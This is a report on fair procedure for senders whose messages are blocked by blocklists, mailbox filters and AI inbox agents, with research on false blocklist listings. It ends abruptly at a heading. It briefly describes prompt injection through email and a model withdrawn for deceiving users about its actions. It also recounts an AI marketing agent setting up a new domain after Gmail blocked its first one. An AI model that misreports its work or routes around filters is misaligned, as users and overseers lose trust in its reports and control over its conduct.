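# Due process for senders when AI agents block or filter messages

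## What happens to a blocked message, and what is due process?

Due process for senders means that when a filter blocks someone's message, the sender has a fair way to find out, object and get a mistake corrected. Email has needed something like this since 1997, when mail servers began using shared lists of suspected spammers to refuse messages. AI agents that read and sort messages for their users raise the problem again, because leaving a message out of a summary can keep it from the reader about as effectively as refusing it at the server.

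Four parties are involved. The sender writes the message, and the user is the person the sender wants to reach. The gatekeeper decides whether the message gets through. The gatekeeper can be whoever runs the user's mail server or a gatekeeper agent, which is an AI agent that decides on the user's behalf whether to show, summarise, set aside, refuse or delete a message. The list operator compiles a blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses or domain names the operator judges to be sources of abuse. A message may pass through several gatekeepers, and the user may have chosen only one of them.

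### From the sender to the reader

Suppose a plumber emails a quote to a customer who asked for one, and the plumber's mail server has the internet address 192.0.2.99. When it connects to the customer's mail server, the customer's server can check that address against a blocklist before any of the message arrives.

The check borrows the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which normally turns names like example.com into numerical addresses. Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, sets out the procedure. The server reverses the four numbers in the sender's address, adds the name of the blocklist and looks up the result as though it were the name of a website. For a list called bad.example.com:

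```
Query:   99.2.0.192.bad.example.com
Answer:  127.0.0.2
```

The answer is a code in the form of an address, and 127.0.0.2 conventionally means that the sender is on the list. If the sender is not listed, the directory has no record and the server receives only a reply that the name does not exist. The operator can also attach a line of text with the reason. In Levine's example, the text reads "Dynamic address" (one that internet providers assign temporarily, often to homes) and links to a page with more detail.

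Codes can also distinguish one reason from another. Spamhaus, which has compiled blocklists for more than 25 years, uses 127.0.0.2 for likely spam sources and 127.0.0.4 for machines that appear to carry malware. Its codes 127.0.0.10 and 127.0.0.11 cover addresses that should not be sending mail directly, often home broadband connections, and Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* warn that this last group is not a list of spammers. But according to Levine, mail servers that check a combined list usually treat any answer as a listing, whatever the code, so they often treat a home broadband address the same way as a likely spam source.

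A listing blocks mail only if someone has configured a mail server to consult the list and act on the result. Some servers refuse the connection at the first match, while others count a match as one factor in an overall score. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) concludes that list operators only publish an opinion, and that the administrator who acts on it is responsible for the block. This describes the mechanism correctly, but the same document puts the number of sites using a popular list in the tens of thousands, and both it and Levine's document describe an administrator who uses a list as entrusting part of the server's management to the operator. Because thousands of servers apply the operator's opinion automatically, it will feel to the plumber much like a decision.

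If the customer's server refuses the quote, it sends back an error code while the connection is still open. The example in Rackspace's *Prevent spam in Postfix* includes the code 554, the sender's address, the name of the blocklist and a link for looking up the listing. The plumber's server still has the message, so it can send the plumber a rejection notice, which most people call a bounce.

Suppose instead that the server accepts the quote. *SMTP* (2025), a revision of the basic mail standard by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), makes a server that accepts a message responsible for delivering it or passing it on. If delivery then fails, the server should normally report the failure to the sender.

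The message then reaches the filter of the mailbox provider, the company that hosts the customer's inbox. This filter can check the text of the message as well as where it came from. It can also use domain reputation, a score or verdict based on a domain name's past behaviour, which the provider often keeps private. Microsoft describes in some detail the filter in Microsoft 365, its service for organisations. A message with a "spam confidence level" of 5 or 6 counts as spam, and 7 to 9 counts as high-confidence spam. Both go to the junk folder by default. Suspected phishing, meaning mail meant to trick the reader into giving up passwords or money, goes to quarantine for 1 to 30 days and is then permanently deleted.

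Users can usually find a quarantined message and release it. In Microsoft's strictest category, high-confidence phishing, they cannot release messages themselves and can at most request release. Marking the plumber as a safe sender beforehand does not help, because Microsoft does not apply users' safe-sender lists to these messages. There are good security reasons for this, since people can be tricked into trusting scammers, but it means a provider's filter can override an explicit instruction from the person it protects. The filter can also reclassify messages that have already reached the mailbox and act on them.

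The user's own agent is the last filter. Even if the plumber's quote gets past the blocklist and the provider's filter and reaches the inbox, the agent may classify it as advertising and leave it out of the morning summary. The user may then not read the quote, even though it was delivered.

### Who finds out

These routes lead to four main outcomes, which differ mostly in who learns that anything happened.

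| Outcome | Does the sender learn of it? | Does the user learn of it? | What becomes of the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a notice | Yes, from the rejection notice | Usually not | The sender still has it and can try another route |
| Quarantine | Usually not | Yes, if the system sends an alert or the user looks | The system holds it for a limited time |
| Omission from a summary | No | Only by opening the mailbox | It stays in the mailbox |
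| Silent discard | No | No | The user has no copy to recover |

A junk folder works much like quarantine here, except that the user can usually open it without anyone's permission.

If the filter refuses the message, the plumber finds out and knows that the quote was genuine, but can't change the customer's filter. If the filter quarantines it, the customer can find the message and often correct the filter, but only if they think to look. If a summary omits it, neither person notices a problem. The plumber gets no bounce and probably concludes that the customer hired someone else, while the customer concludes that the plumber never replied.

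Telling the sender about a block is easy and fairly safe during the connection, because the refusal goes back to the machine that is trying to deliver the message. Afterwards, the gatekeeper has to rely on the return address, which Spamhaus points out is forged in most spam. When it is forged, the notice goes to a stranger who didn't send the message. Mail administrators call this backscatter, and at the scale of spam it becomes a nuisance too.

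The IETF tells servers to report failed deliveries, but its default for hostile content is to send no notice. IETF's *Sieve Email Filtering*, which covers filtering rules written in the Sieve language, likewise prefers refusal during the connection and lets software drop the notice when the message is probably spam. An AI agent that works on a delivered inbox acts too late to refuse messages safely in this way. If it wrote back to the apparent sender of everything it hid, it would bother innocent people and confirm to some spammers that the address was in use.

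Silent discard is still not a good default. The IETF accepts that servers do it in practice, but calls it "extremely dangerous" because people stop relying on mail that may disappear without notice. It would limit the practice to cases such as messages that are almost certainly seriously fraudulent. A gatekeeper that is unsure can quarantine the message instead, which preserves it and avoids sending backscatter to strangers.

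### What due process means

In law, due process is the fair procedure that a state owes people when it takes away something the law protects, such as their liberty or property. For a blocked sender, it has five elements:

- Notice: the sender learns that the gatekeeper stopped the message.
- Reasons: the sender learns which rule the gatekeeper applied and on what grounds.
- A chance to answer: the sender can give facts or arguments to someone able to act on them.
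- An impartial decision: whoever reviews the block has no stake in upholding it.
- A timely remedy: if the block was wrong, the correction comes while it can still do some good.

Most of this comes from US constitutional law. Judge Henry Friendly's article "Some Kind of Hearing" lists basic procedural rights, including an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and an opportunity to give reasons against it. His list remains highly influential, according to the encyclopedia entry *Procedural due process*. The remedy needs its own place on the list for senders because a message can become useless before a dispute is settled. If the plumber wins the dispute a month later, someone else will already have fixed the customer's pipes, and the quarantine may have deleted the quote.

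Due process rules protect people "not from the deprivation, but from the mistaken or unjustified deprivation", according to a court quoted in *Procedural Due Process*, a commentary on the US Constitution. Applied to email, this gives the plumber a claim to a correct decision under the customer's rules, but it gives no sender a right to have a message read.

The procedure does not have to be elaborate, and it does not always have to come before the action. Justia's *Procedural Due Process* gives the example of tax collection, where the state may seize a taxpayer's personal property as long as a hearing follows. A mail server cannot hold a hearing before it refuses each piece of spam, so any review almost has to come after the block.

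Constitutions generally require due process from states, not from private companies that filter messages. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974). Catherine Jackson lived in York, Pennsylvania, and bought her electricity from a private company. In October 1971 its employees visited twice, about the account and about a meter that the company believed someone had tampered with. Four days after the second visit, the company cut off her power without further notice. Jackson sued, arguing that she was entitled to notice, a hearing and an opportunity to pay whatever she owed.

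She lost, with three justices dissenting. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the majority, accepted that the company was heavily regulated, had at least a partial monopoly and provided an arguably essential service. He held that these facts did not make its decision an act of the state, even though the state's utility commission had allowed the company to cut off customers who did not pay. Jackson had to show a close connection between the state and the disconnection itself.

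A mailbox provider or the maker of an AI agent looks even further from the state than an electricity company does, so a blocked sender in the United States will rarely succeed with a constitutional claim against one. A government office that filters letters from citizens is part of the state, so a claim against it does not face the same obstacle. Statutes and contracts can bind private companies where constitutions do not. Whether the people and companies that run private filters have moral duties is a separate question. Outside those legal duties, due process serves as a standard for judging filters. In system design, the corresponding term is contestability, which means that an affected person can challenge a decision and have it reconsidered and, if wrong, reversed.

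### Four kinds of error, and a complaint that is not about error

A challenge must claim that the block was wrong. In this report, a block is wrongful if the user's own rules, correctly applied to the facts, would have let the message through. The user's rules are the standard because the mailbox belongs to the user. A list operator can follow its own policy exactly and still cause a wrongful block if that policy catches mail the user's rules would admit.

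Sometimes the gatekeeper has its facts wrong. A blocklist names the plumber's server as a source of spam, though it never sent any. Lewis and Sergeant describe lists that gained false entries because data was corrupted or detection software malfunctioned badly. An AI agent makes the same kind of error if it mistakes the plumber for an impostor. Evidence can settle these cases, provided the sender knows the allegation.

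Misapplying a rule is a different problem, because the facts may be correct. The customer tells an agent to hide unsolicited sales pitches, and the agent hides a quote that the customer requested. Mail servers can make a more mechanical version of this mistake. Spamhaus returns special codes when a query fails, such as 127.255.255.255 when a client has sent too many queries. A server that reads every answer as a listing will then refuse senders who are on no list. Someone has to fix how the gatekeeper applies the rule, because more evidence of the plumber's good character would not help.

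Some blocks are too broad. If one customer of a hosting company sends spam, a list operator may list the whole range of neighbouring addresses, including the plumber's. A collateral listing like this covers innocent senders because they share an address, network or domain with an abuser. Lewis and Sergeant see nothing wrong with this as long as the operator discloses it, since some administrators want a list that aggressive. That seems a reasonable defence of the operator, but it is a much weaker answer to the plumber's customer, who only wanted to keep out spam, lost a quote, and probably has no idea which lists the server checks.

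Entries also go out of date. The plumber's server really was infected in March, but the plumber cleaned it in April and it is still listed in June. Or the plumber may have taken over an address that was listed because of a previous user's abuse. In Lewis and Sergeant's experience, error rates on some automated lists rise with the time since abuse was last seen, which is one reason they recommend that listings expire. An agent that remembers a bad verdict about a sender and never revisits it will have the same problem.

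The fifth case involves no error. Suppose the plumber sends an unsolicited advertisement to someone who has told their agent to hide all advertising. The agent has the facts right and has applied a current rule as its user meant it. The plumber may think the rule foolish, and may even be right that the recipient would have liked the offer, but an appeal would have nothing to correct. The IETF treats it as well established that a mail server may refuse mail for any operational or technical reason that makes sense to the site running it, though it warns that too much selectivity would threaten email as a whole. An individual deciding what to read has, if anything, a stronger claim to refuse messages.

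This case can be hard to tell apart from a misapplied rule or a block drawn too widely. The sender sees a refusal, or more often silence, and cannot tell which of the three caused it. The user's wording may not settle the question either. An instruction to "hide advertising" does not make clear what should happen to a quote with a discount offer at the bottom. Only the user can say what the rule was meant to cover, so a reviewer who hears only from the sender may reverse a decision the user intended.

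## How do AI agents decide which messages their users see?

Instructions such as "hide advertising" are only a small part of what a gatekeeper agent uses to make decisions. The personal agents that AI companies launched in autumn 2026 also learn from a user's past behaviour and can search the user's calendar and old correspondence. Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots in September, and Anthropic launched Duet in October. Google has connected its Gemini assistant to Gmail. These companies mostly present their agents as telling users what needs attention, rather than as filters, but to do this an agent must also decide which messages to leave out.

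### From the inbox to the morning brief

The user first gives the agent access to the mailbox by connecting an account. According to the technology site tbreak, Muse connects to apps, including email, one at a time and can keep working after the user closes it. Access to several apps could prevent some wrongful blocks. For example, an agent that can search old threads can find a customer's request for a quote from a plumber, which no blocklist would contain.

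Next, the agent has to detect new mail. OpenAI lets some ChatGPT users create tasks that run whenever a message arrives in Gmail, with optional conditions on the sender or subject. The task ignores messages that don't meet the conditions, so a simple rule may filter messages before a language model reads them. Duet instead checks the user's apps every few hours, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic's new Claude Duet app messages you before you ask*.

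The agent then judges the message against what it knows of the user's wishes, some of which the user states directly. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set preferences about what a dot may do. The agent learns the rest over time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots "learn what matters to you", and the Japanese edition of OpenAI's launch post, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that they keep learning from feedback. Google uses connected data, including email, to give Gemini insights about users and their relationships, according to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*.

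A block is wrongful if the user's own rules would have let the message through, which is harder to judge when the agent infers those rules from the user's behavior. Suppose a customer ignores several emails from tradespeople in March, and in June the agent hides a plumber's quote. The agent has guessed a rule about tradespeople that the customer never made. If the customer would reject that rule, the block seems wrongful even though the agent applied the rule consistently.

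Finally, the agent can alert the user at once, put the message in a summary, file it away, answer it, or leave it where it is without mentioning it. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes an early test in which the journalist Casey Newton's dot declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule. With a refusal like this, the sender at least gets an answer and can propose another time.

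What an agent can do with messages depends on its permissions, which are not always easy to establish. Anthropic's *Gmail*, the listing for Claude's connection to Gmail, includes tools for creating filters, marking messages as spam, replying and sending. Anthropic's setup guide, also titled *Gmail*, describes a connection that only reads and searches email. For senders, a bad judgement affects one summary if Claude only reads email, but a Gmail filter that Claude creates keeps acting on later messages without any fresh judgement about them.

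### What users learn about the messages left out

In *Blame My AI Agent*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026) describes handing this job to AI agents. For years he cleared his inbox every day, largely by snoozing messages to return later, and he suspects he spent more time managing email than answering it. When he started using agents, he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself, but a few months later he relies on what they flag.

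Siegler gets a morning summary from each of Muse, Dots and Duet. He also had Muse build a constantly updated overview of his inbox, with a checklist of messages that need a reply and any deadlines. Muse added the status of replies he was waiting for, which he hadn't explicitly requested. He has since found Duet the most useful of the three. Google's equivalent impressed him least, even though Google owns Gmail. He suggests that people who haven't heard back from him lately blame his agent.

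He still won't let the agents write his replies, because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name. He understandably guards his outgoing mail much more closely than his incoming mail, since a bad reply is embarrassing and somebody will probably point it out, while nobody points out a message he never saw. He thinks the agents are very good at picking out what matters, and he had some basis for this while he was checking both. Now that he relies on them, he has fewer chances to find a miss, so his experience is weaker evidence of how well they choose. Running three agents gives him a partial check, because one may flag what another leaves out, but most people will probably use only one.

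The companies' safeguards have a similar gap. Duet asks for approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes files, according to BriefTea. OpenAI describes a separate check before dots act. These are sensible protections against harmful actions, but they would probably not catch an agent that fails to mention an email, since there is no action to approve.

Anthropic's *Claude Duet* includes a sample morning brief for the owner of a small chain of cafés. Its five items include a job candidate whose other offer expires at 6 p.m. and a health permit that needs a $640 payment. The brief doesn't give the number of messages Duet read or left out. Anthropic says Duet then "goes quiet until something needs you." The owner can't tell from the brief, or from the silence after it, whether Duet misjudged an important message and left it out.

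Anthropic does warn users about this in general terms. *Claude Duet looks like an inbox with a conscience* (claudenews, 2026) reports that Duet can misread urgency and miss things that arrive between check-ins. A delay of a few hours could matter to someone like the job candidate with the 6 p.m. deadline. *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026) advises users to start with low-stakes tasks and keep checking how Duet sorts things. That's good advice, but it leaves users with some of the work they wanted the agent to take over.

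Meta's AI agent, Muse, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with a built-in browser that the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Watching the browser would help a user catch a wrong purchase, but probably not an email that Muse read and passed over. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that its agent can make mistakes, and asks users to supervise it. To find mail that an agent left out, users would have to check the inbox themselves.

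A user could also ask the agent what it left out, but the answer is useful only if it is accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned. Even so, a log that the agent can't edit would be safer to rely on than the agent's own account.

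### Why people want agents to filter

Much of the demand for filtering comes from AI-written mail. In *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, Voorhees blames a "tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" for making his inbox unmanageable in 2026. The software developer Paul Kafasis used to accept the weekly chore of checking his spam quarantine because nearly everything that reached his inbox was valid, but because of AI that is no longer true. In *My inbox*, Birchler (2026) quotes Kafasis and complains of getting pitches that mention one of his posts or videos and then recommend something the sender has built.

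Older filters have difficulty catching these pitches and phishing emails because AI can make each message different and tailor it to the reader. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that found AI-generated content in 82.6% of phishing emails, and an experiment in which fully automated, personalised phishing got 54% of recipients to click, 4.5 times the rate for generic messages. An attacker can send such a message from their own properly configured domain and pass the technical checks on where it came from, so to catch it, a filter has to consider what the message claims.

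Agents also have a security problem that human readers don't. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions to the AI inside an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them. Google warns that the agent may see these instructions even when the user can't. If the agent has permission to send mail, it could forward private documents to the attacker.

A service can filter messages before an agent reads them. MachineMail, which launched in November 2026, gives AI agents their own inboxes and scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent sees it. Neely (2026) argues in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* that attackers can automate repeated attempts on an agent, whereas the same attack on a cautious person takes months. More people will soon have this problem. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users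 worldwide* that OpenAI plans to give its Dots agents their own email addresses so that users can copy them into conversations.

Inboxes for agents can still use traditional blocklists. Nylas, a company that provides such inboxes to software developers, lets them turn on blocklist checks and a test for suspicious message headers. Developers can also set how aggressively the system treats mail as spam, on a scale from 0.1 to 5.0, and Nylas recommends starting at 1.0. They can write rules that block an address, a domain or all domains with a given ending, such as .xyz. If a developer sets none of these options, every message goes to the agent's inbox.

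A Nylas block rule refuses a message during the connection, so the agent never reads it. This is good protection against instructions hidden in messages, but a broad rule against a plumber's domain can also block a genuine quote that the agent would have recognised.

When a rule fails to run, for example because the system can't look up a list, Nylas blocks the message but returns a temporary error, code 451, which signals the sender's server to try again later. If the fault clears in time, the customer still gets the plumber's quote, just later. This is much better than refusing the mail outright, as misconfigured servers do when they treat a failed Spamhaus query as a listing.

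### The Pragmatic Engineer's anti-AI bot

ColonistOne, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, does the marketing for The Colony, a social network whose users are AI agents. In 2026 it emailed Gergely Orosz, who runs The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, and proposed a story about groups of agents that keep agreeing with one another and stop correcting mistakes.

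The next day it received a reply from "The Pragmatic Engineer's anti-AI bot". The bot wrote that the newsletter was getting too many AI-written emails and that its policy was to have at most an AI read them. The bot had found the message to be AI-generated and "borderline AI slop", and would not forward it to a human. In a postscript, it said that "the complete domain is blocked" and advised the sender not to write again.

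ColonistOne reproduced the reply in an article posted under the name of Colin Easton, *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*. This is the blocked sender's account, and the newsletter might tell it differently. The word "permanently" is also the sender's. The reply's instruction was only to avoid emailing the newsletter "going forward."

An older kind of filter had already blocked this sender. Gmail had been refusing mail from The Colony's main domain, which was eight months old, because of its low reputation. ColonistOne then set up a separate domain, col.ad, with the standard records that let a receiving server check where mail comes from. A new business might reasonably do this, but a spammer might too, and a filter that checks only the domain would struggle to tell them apart.

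The bot seems to have made no error with the email itself. Orosz is entitled to refuse AI-written pitches, and an AI wrote this one. The story idea might have been good, but that doesn't give the sender grounds for an appeal.

The case shows less about the bot's accuracy than ColonistOne suggests. ColonistOne concluded that the bot had recognised AI writing from the text, since nothing in the technical headers identified the sender as an AI. But ColonistOne also mentions that its email signature discloses that it is an AI, so the bot may have read that instead. A person whose writing resembles a chatbot's could receive the same reply, which would be a factual error.

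The domain block is harder to justify. The policy concerned AI-written email, but a block on col.ad would also stop email that people at The Colony wrote themselves. Few people may have been writing from that domain, because ColonistOne had set up the mailbox for its own outreach. But the same response to one AI-written message from a university could block thousands of staff and students. The reply also gave no end date, so the block could outlast any reason for it.

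The reply did well on two parts of due process, notice and reasons. ColonistOne knew within a day that no human would read its email, and why, which is more than most blocked senders learn. But it had no chance to answer. The bot gave no address for objections, and the same bot would presumably handle any objection sent from the blocked domain. Any appeal process would need some way to keep senders from using it to send more pitches.

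The notice also led the sender, ColonistOne, to drop four follow-ups and a new pitch to a professor that it had been about to send, which spared a few people unwanted mail. But ColonistOne also published a list of the kinds of recipients it thought cold email could still reach, such as universities and small personal domains, which helped other senders work out whom to try.

### How often the filters get it wrong

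Liu and colleagues measured errors in PiMRef, a phishing filter they built from small language models. It checks whether senders are who they claim to be, in three steps:

1. It finds the identity that the email claims for its sender, such as PayPal.
2. It looks up that organisation's real email domains in a database, which an AI search agent helps maintain.
3. It looks for a request to do something, such as click a link or reply.

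If an email asks for action and its sender's domain doesn't match the organisation it claims to come from, PiMRef raises an alert and gives the mismatch as its reason. A sender who learns of the alert can contest it fairly easily by showing that the organisation does use the domain. It's hard to know what evidence would rebut a spam score that comes with no explanation.

The phishing detector PiMRef wrongly flagged 0.81% of legitimate emails, a lower rate than the rival systems the researchers tested, including ChatSpamDetector, which uses a large language model to judge emails. PiMRef caught 90.7% to 93.1% of the phishing emails in two established collections and 86.4% of 14,672 targeted phishing emails that the researchers generated with AI.

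A false-positive rate of 0.81% can make a large share of alerts wrong, because most people get far more legitimate mail than phishing. If 10 messages in 1,000 were phishing, PiMRef would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about eight of the 990 legitimate messages, so nearly half of its alerts would be mistakes. Someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day would have almost 300 wrongly flagged in a year.

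The researchers got better results on 12,289 real emails, where about 90% of the alerts were correct. But some of those emails came from spam feeds and decoy accounts set up to attract attacks, so they probably included more phishing than an ordinary inbox does. The errors also probably affect some senders more than others. For example, a plumber could look a lot like an impostor if he introduces himself as a boiler manufacturer's approved installer, writes from his own domain and asks the customer to confirm a date.

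None of this measures how well an agent writes a morning brief. PiMRef deals only with phishing, not with advertising or other unwanted mail, and it checks a matter of fact, whether the sender is an impostor. Whether Duet's choices are right depends on what Siegler needed to see, so measuring its error rate would mean showing him the messages it left out and asking him. That rate could well be higher than PiMRef's, because the question is vaguer and his answer may change from week to week.

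### How an agent differs from a blocklist

A blocklist filters messages by the sender's address or domain, regardless of their content. An AI agent can read a plumber's quote, recognize that the customer asked for it, and show it to the customer even if the plumber's email address or domain has a poor reputation. This should help many innocent senders. But an agent can also reject a message because of how it is written, and a sender can't disprove a judgment like "borderline AI slop" the way they can prove that their server never sent spam.

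Agents are also less consistent than blocklists. A blocklist generally returns the same answer to every server that queries it until the operator changes the entry, so the plumber can look up the listing and show it to someone else. Language models usually generate their answers with some randomness, and an agent's judgement can also depend on its memory, the user's calendar and other messages that arrived that morning. If the plumber sends the same quote again and it gets through, that doesn't explain why the first one didn't. A reviewer who reruns the decision may get a different result, so they may need a record of the information the agent had at the time.

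An agent's mistake normally affects only one user, while a false blocklist entry can lead thousands of servers to block a sender at once. This difference is smaller if many agents use the same model and make the same mistake.

The rules are also more private. Anyone can look up what the Spamhaus blocklist code 127.0.0.4 means. An agent works from its user's instructions and from preferences it has inferred. The user may never have seen the inferred preferences written down, and can't correct rules they can't see. Users have good reasons to keep some of their instructions and preferences from senders. For example, few people would want a relative to learn that an agent ranks the relative's emails below household bills.

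The most important difference for due process is that an agent can withhold a message without leaving any sign of it. If it leaves a plumber's quote out of a customer's morning summary, the plumber's server still records a successful delivery, and the summary looks complete to the customer.

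## How do legitimate senders end up on blocklists?

Mail servers leave more evidence of their blocks than AI agents do. When a server refuses a message, the rejection notice often names the blocklist it used, so anyone with enough notices can work out who uses which list. In *HADES Attack*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with 190 million notices that Coremail received between June 2022 and September 2023. Coremail is a Chinese company that provides email to more than 20,000 businesses. They found 307,244 domains that used blocklists to refuse mail, and more than 90% of those domains relied on Spamhaus. Nearly 95% appeared to use only one list. The real number of domains is higher, because some servers don't name the list. One notice read only "Listed in Many RBLs" (RBL is an older name for a blocklist).

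Researchers sent test messages to 15 popular mailbox providers, and seven of them rejected more than 99% of the mail from an address on Spamhaus' list.

Most senders on blocklists probably belong there. Legitimate senders often end up on them because a blocklist usually records internet addresses, and many people can use the same address, either at once or on different days.

### Sharing an address with a spammer

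IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind of internet address, are scarce, so internet providers make customers share them. Network address translation (NAT) lets a household, an office or thousands of mobile customers use one public address at the same time, so one infected laptop can put all of them on a blocklist. Providers also reassign dynamic addresses from one customer to the next, and a customer can receive an address that is already blocklisted because of a previous user.

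Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked for NAT and dynamic addresses on 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020. To find NAT addresses, they contacted users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If two users answered from the same address at the same time, at least two people were sharing it. To find dynamic addresses, they used logs from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices on people's home connections, and picked out the devices whose address changed about once a day.

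About 60% of the blocklists contained at least one NAT address, and about 53% at least one dynamic address. As many as 78 users shared a single listed address, and reused addresses stayed listed for up to 44 days.

Most cases were much milder. The researchers found only two users behind 68.5% of the NAT addresses on the lists, and fewer than ten behind 97.8%. Dynamic addresses came off the lists after three days on average, and NAT addresses after ten. The reused addresses the researchers found made up only about 2% of the 2.2 million addresses on the lists.

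All of these figures are probably too low, though. The study counts an office of 200 people with two BitTorrent users as two people, and it doesn't count an office with one at all. The 44 days were also the entire second monitoring period, so some of those addresses may have stayed on the lists longer.

It's harder to say how much of this affects email, because many of the 151 lists track other abuse, such as attacks on websites, and people at home normally send mail through their provider's server. But mail servers have the same problem, because many customers share a few machines. Li and colleagues checked the outgoing servers of some of the most popular domains and found that up to 77% had been on a blocklist at some point. About half the domains sent their mail from fewer than 20 servers. If even large organisations' servers are blocklisted this often, the plumber can't avoid the problem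 just by choosing a well-known host.

Many network operators know that reused addresses make blocklists less accurate. Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 operators in July and August 2019. They found that 85% used blocklists from outside their own organisation, 59% used lists to block traffic directly, and 35% used them as an input to another system. Of the only 34 who answered the questions about reused addresses, 26 thought dynamic addressing made blocklists less accurate and 19 thought NAT did. The researchers recruited through mailing lists for network engineers, so the percentages are rough, but a fair number of operators clearly block with lists they know to be inaccurate.

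Some of the operators had written their own exceptions for address ranges they believed to be dynamic. One checked its addresses against blocklists before assigning them to new customers. This precaution seems easy, and it would keep a hosting company's new customers, such as the plumber, from inheriting a previous customer's listing.

A much larger study, *The Abuse Sharing Economy* (Thomas, Amira and colleagues, 2016), examined 45 million addresses that Google had caught abusing six of its services, including Gmail and YouTube, between 7 and 21 April 2015. It found that 62% of them also carried legitimate traffic. Blocking only the most abusive 1% would still block legitimate senders, because those addresses were even more likely to carry legitimate traffic.

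The same data are a reason not to block an abuser's neighbours. Among ranges of 256 addresses where a Google service detected any abuse, between 78% and 96%, depending on the service, contained just one abusive address in the two weeks. Yet some list operators cover whole ranges. UCEPROTECT has one list for blocks of addresses and another for entire networks, and Li and colleagues found 3,304 domains that used at least one of its lists. An operator may want to pressure a hosting company that tolerates spammers, and a wide listing can do that, but the plumber's presence on such a list is then very weak evidence about the plumber's own conduct.

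### Old and borrowed evidence

A correct listing can quickly become wrong. In the Google data, 66% of the abusive addresses were abusive on only one day out of 14. Devices that contacted Google every day used an average of 20 addresses over the two weeks, and only 34% of personal computers still had their original address after one week. So if an operator correctly lists a home connection and keeps the entry for a week, somebody else will often have the address by then.

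Blocklist entries can go out of date even when an address keeps the same user. Thomas and colleagues looked at addresses whose user had not changed for at least a week. For abuse other than email spam and malware hosting, 72% to 80% of these addresses were abusive on only one day, perhaps because attackers moved on to avoid detection.

Spam is more persistent than other kinds of abuse. Of the 1% of addresses that sent Gmail the most spam, 52% sent some every day. That makes it hard to choose one expiry period for every blocklist entry. A day might be about right for a home connection but much too short for a server rented to send spam.

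Evidence of abuse gets weaker again when one service relies on another's reports. Companies pool these reports in threat exchanges, and Thomas and colleagues built an experimental one from the six Google services. They estimated that if a service had blocked every address reported by another, it would have stopped 6% to 16% of new legitimate users from registering accounts. They call this an upper bound because some of those users may have been abusers whom the service had missed. The figure doesn't carry over directly to email because it measures account registrations.

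The benefits were fairly modest. An average service could have caught 14% of its abuse this way, and at most 13% of Gmail's spam came from addresses that were attacking another Google service at the same time. Thomas and colleagues concluded that blocking addresses outright based on other services' reports did too much damage, and suggested using the reports as one signal among several.

Reports borrowed from other services can mislead partly because services define abuse differently. In an example from the paper, one social network treats five new accounts from the same address in a short time as an attack, while another considers this normal for a mobile connection. A shared entry usually doesn't include the definition of abuse used to make the judgment it records.

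AI agents could wrongly block legitimate senders if their makers let them share verdicts about senders. For example, one user's agent might hide a plumber's quote because that user has already hired someone. If the agent passes on "unwanted sender" without the reason, other agents may hide the plumber's quotes from customers who are still waiting for them.

### Spam traps, by accident and on purpose

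Blocklist operators get much of their evidence from spam traps, which are email addresses that no real person uses. Since nobody at such an address can have asked for mail, operators treat anyone who writes to it as a probable spammer. Some traps have never belonged to anyone, while others are recycled addresses that a real person used before they lapsed.

Honest senders can hit spam traps by accident. A plumber who emails every customer from the past ten years may write to someone whose old address is now a trap. Li and colleagues found that many trap domains are misspellings of popular ones, so if a customer mistypes an address on a form, the plumber's reply can go to a trap. Coremail's customers tried to send 187,990 emails to Spamhaus' traps in 15 months. Some of those were no doubt real spam. They were a small part of Coremail's traffic, but according to Li and colleagues they could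 noticeably reduce the share of mail that Coremail's servers delivered. Customers of the same provider share those servers, so one customer's typing mistakes can keep other customers' mail from being delivered.

Outsiders can also create this evidence deliberately. The researchers set up their own servers, which had never sent spam, and got them listed by 14 operators, including Spamhaus. Listing took as little as three minutes and never more than 24 hours. Nearly all the domains in the Coremail data that used blocklists relied on an operator whose list the researchers could manipulate.

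The researchers attacked only their own servers, so the experiment shows that false listings are possible and cheap, but not how often anyone does this to a competitor or an enemy. The servers were also new, with no history. The researchers think this made little difference, because so many established servers have been on blocklists too, but they didn't test one.

Still, the result weakens the case for treating a trap hit as proof. A hit shows that a message reached an address nobody uses, but not who caused it to go there or why. The researchers could get a domain listed by three of the operators even though its owner had sent nothing. That owner can truthfully say "we never sent this", but the operator's records may look the same as they would for a spammer.

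A sender listed for hitting a spam trap can't easily contest the listing, because operators have to keep their traps secret to stop spammers from avoiding them. Since the sender has nothing to examine, the operator needs another way to check its own evidence. For instance, it could check whether a server with years of ordinary traffic had changed its behaviour in any other way before it hit the trap.

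Li and colleagues reported the problem to all 14 operators. Five acknowledged it and one of those was willing to fix it, while others hesitated because of the cost. The operator bears that cost, but a false listing harms the sender and the people waiting for the sender's mail. Four domain registries, which together manage 51 endings such as .com, delete domains that appear on blocklists, so a false listing could also take down a business's website.

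### When the list itself breaks

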